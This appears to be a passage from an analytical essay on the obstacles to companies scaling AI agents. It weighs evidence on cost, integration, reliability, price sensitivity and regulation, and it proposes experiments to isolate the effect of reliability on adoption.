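The gap between large and small companies is at least as wide, in proportion, for coding agents as for agents in general. Among large organisations, 31 percent are scaling coding agents, and the overall figure of about 20 percent implies roughly 14 percent at smaller ones. If fixed costs were holding small companies back, the gap should be narrower for coding agents, because suppliers sell them ready to use and have already paid for much of the engineering. But many small companies have no programmers, so this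 doesn't rule out the fixed-cost explanation for those that do.

Comparing projects within the same organisations removes some of these differences. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) examined some of the top 100 organisations on GitHub and found coding agents in 60 percent of their newer projects, compared with about 15 percent of their older ones. These organisations can use the same models for both, and version control makes changes equally easy to undo in old and new code.

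This difference between old and new projects could support both the integration and reliability explanations. An old project has years of unwritten decisions behind it and programmers with settled ways of working, which can make agents harder to integrate. Agents probably also make more mistakes in old code for the same reasons, and those mistakes can do more damage because more people depend on the program. Many of the newer projects were also about AI agents, so their programmers were unusually keen to use them.

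*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found a similar split across a much larger collection of code. Projects tended to adopt agents either at the start or after years of development. The late adopters show that an old codebase can delay adoption without preventing it.

### What happens after a better model

If unreliability is keeping companies from scaling AI agents, adoption or autonomy should jump when a much better model comes out. Anthropic found no such jumps in the length of the longest turns in Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from Jellyfish customers, reports a jump between Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7. The cutoff for the longest 0.1 percent of turns stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, but spiked above 150 minutes with Opus 4.7 before settling near 90.

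Users apparently tried longer jobs on the new model and then went back to jobs of about the usual length, which is weak evidence for a lasting effect. However, a faster model may fit more work into the same 90 minutes, and the programmers who switched first were probably the most ambitious. Turn length also includes time when the agent is idle. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

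Adoption on GitHub rose quickly, but the timing doesn't show why. *Agentic Much?* dates most of the rise to between March and October 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put the share of projects with traces of agents at 15 to 19 percent in mid-October, and the share had grown by roughly half by late February. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, Google's Jules first appears in February 2025, Claude Code in March and OpenAI's Codex in May. Each product combined a capable model with a convenient way to use it, so either the capability or the convenience could have caused the rise.

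A sudden rise in these counts can also come from a change in how agents sign their work. Khosravani and Mockus found about 850,000 code changes by Claude Code in data up to October 2025, but a search for its official account alone found only 3.3 percent of them. If a supplier changed its default signature, a researcher using one search method could record a sharp rise or fall in adoption in a month when programmers had changed nothing.

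If running costs were the main obstacle to scaling agents, buyers should switch to cheaper models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that demand responded little to price overall. Buyers kept using expensive models heavily when they were better, although some very cheap models attracted a lot of new use. This suggests that quality matters more than price to many existing buyers.

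The comparison between models makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is, because more expensive models are usually better. The data leave out companies that buy nothing now but would buy the best model at half the price. "Better" also covers much more than reliability. A buyer may pay extra for a model that can solve harder problems even if its results vary just as much from one run to the next.

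### Regulated industries

If reliability and control problems explain slow scaling, agents should be rarest where mistakes are serious and regulators are strict. Technology companies lead in using agents, but healthcare is close behind. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* found that survey respondents in technology, media and telecommunications, and healthcare were the most likely to report using agents in 2025. Healthcare's use was strongest in knowledge management and IT.

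Healthcare organisations can use agents heavily without involving them in decisions about patients. If an agent writes a program that schedules operating rooms, programmers can test it before any hospital depends on it. Among companies that use AI in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32 percent said they had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The figure was higher among technology companies (41 percent), healthcare organisations (39 percent), and banks and other financial institutions (36 percent).

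Healthcare organisations build software with agents about as readily as technology companies do, but Sinch found that they moved the fewest pilots of customer-facing agents into production. Regulation and the consequences of errors therefore seem to influence which tasks organisations give agents more than whether they use agents at all. This is some of the better evidence that the consequences of errors matter, because it compares different tasks within one regulated industry.

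The evidence is thin, though. McKinsey's healthcare figure comes from 47 respondents, so the true share could be from about 25 to 53 percent. Sinch surveyed different companies and asked about different agents. A decision not to buy software doesn't directly measure how much a company uses agents. Old computer systems could also explain why so few customer-facing agents reach production in healthcare.

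### Experiments on beliefs and use

In an experiment, researchers can change one obstacle and leave the others alone. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, did this with employers' beliefs about automation. They asked German tax advisers how much of their profession's work could be automated by software, then showed a random selection of them estimates from a government research institute. The institute estimated that software could automate all of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62 percent of a tax adviser's. Most employers had guessed lower than these estimates.

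Employers who saw the estimates were more likely to say they intended to adopt AI, but their hiring plans and job advertisements didn't change. The technology was the same for everyone, so some of these employers had been holding back because they underestimated it. Their ignorance therefore met the test for a binding constraint, at least on their plans to adopt AI. But the estimates covered what software could do in principle, and an adviser who believes that software could file a tax return may still not trust it to file a hundred in a row correctly.

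Social pressure can also reduce the use of AI that works. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted images with AI recommendations. Those who knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI relied on it 14 percent less than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower. The AI was equally accurate in both groups, so its errors can't explain the difference. Employees may similarly ignore an agent's good advice to impress their boss, leaving the agent unused after the company has bought it.

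Telling people how accurate an AI is doesn't necessarily change how they use it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found no meaningful difference in how participants responded to an AI's advice between those who were given information about its accuracy and those who weren't. But the information had little to correct, because both groups ended up with almost the same average belief about the AI's overall accuracy, 68 percent with the information and 67 percent without. Managers who had badly overestimated an agent might react more strongly, and they would also have more to lose than study participants.

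Uncertainty about quality could hold back companies even when good agents exist. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) bases an experiment on the economic theory of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. It varies how much users know about AI systems and how many of the systems are poor. Suppose half the refund agents on the market would save a shop $100,000 a year and the other half would cost it $150,000. If the shop can't tell them apart, buying one at random would lose it $25,000 a year on average, so it buys none. Better information would then raise adoption even if no agent became more reliable.

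None of these experiments varies an agent's reliability and then records what companies do with that agent. The Alibaba experiment comes closest to real use, but it compares having an agent with not having one. The industry-level analysis by Cette and colleagues covers real adoption but doesn't measure how often AI gets things wrong.

### How to isolate reliability

A supplier of refund agents could run the missing experiment by offering the same agent at the same price to a large group of online shops. For a random half of the shops, the supplier's staff would correct most of the agent's errors before its decisions reached the shop, without telling the shops, so that the agent seemed to be right 99 percent of the time instead of 90. Half of the shops with corrections and half of those without, also chosen at random, would get an engineer to connect the agent to their systems. After a year,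 the supplier would count how many shops still used the agent, how many kinds of request they gave it, and how many refunds it made without approval.

If the more reliable agent spread further even without the engineer, unreliability was limiting its use. If it spread further only in shops that also had the engineer, those shops needed both the reliability and the engineer. Another group could get the ordinary agent and be told accurately how often it made errors on their own requests. This would show whether shops needed a more reliable agent or only needed to know how reliable the ordinary one was. The supplier would have to tell shops in advance that people might see their customers' data.

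With about 325 shops, the supplier would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 30 to 45 percent due to reliability. Testing whether the effect of reliability depends on integration would require about 1,300 shops, four times as many, if that interaction were equally large. Testing the report on error rates as well would require still more.

Researchers could get a cheaper answer by asking managers to choose between hypothetical agents. One agent might make errors in 1 percent of refunds and take six months to connect to the company's systems, while another makes errors in 5 percent and works the next day. From many such choices, researchers could estimate how much delay or expense managers would accept for fewer errors. Managers may choose differently when they are spending real money, but this method would require them to weigh obstacles against one another, which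 ordinary surveys rarely do.

Model developers could also release a more reliable model to their business customers in random order over a few months. They could then check whether the customers who got it first removed approval steps or gave their agents new kinds of work sooner than those still waiting. If customers with the new model kept the same permissions and tasks, the developer would have good reason to look for the obstacle outside the model.
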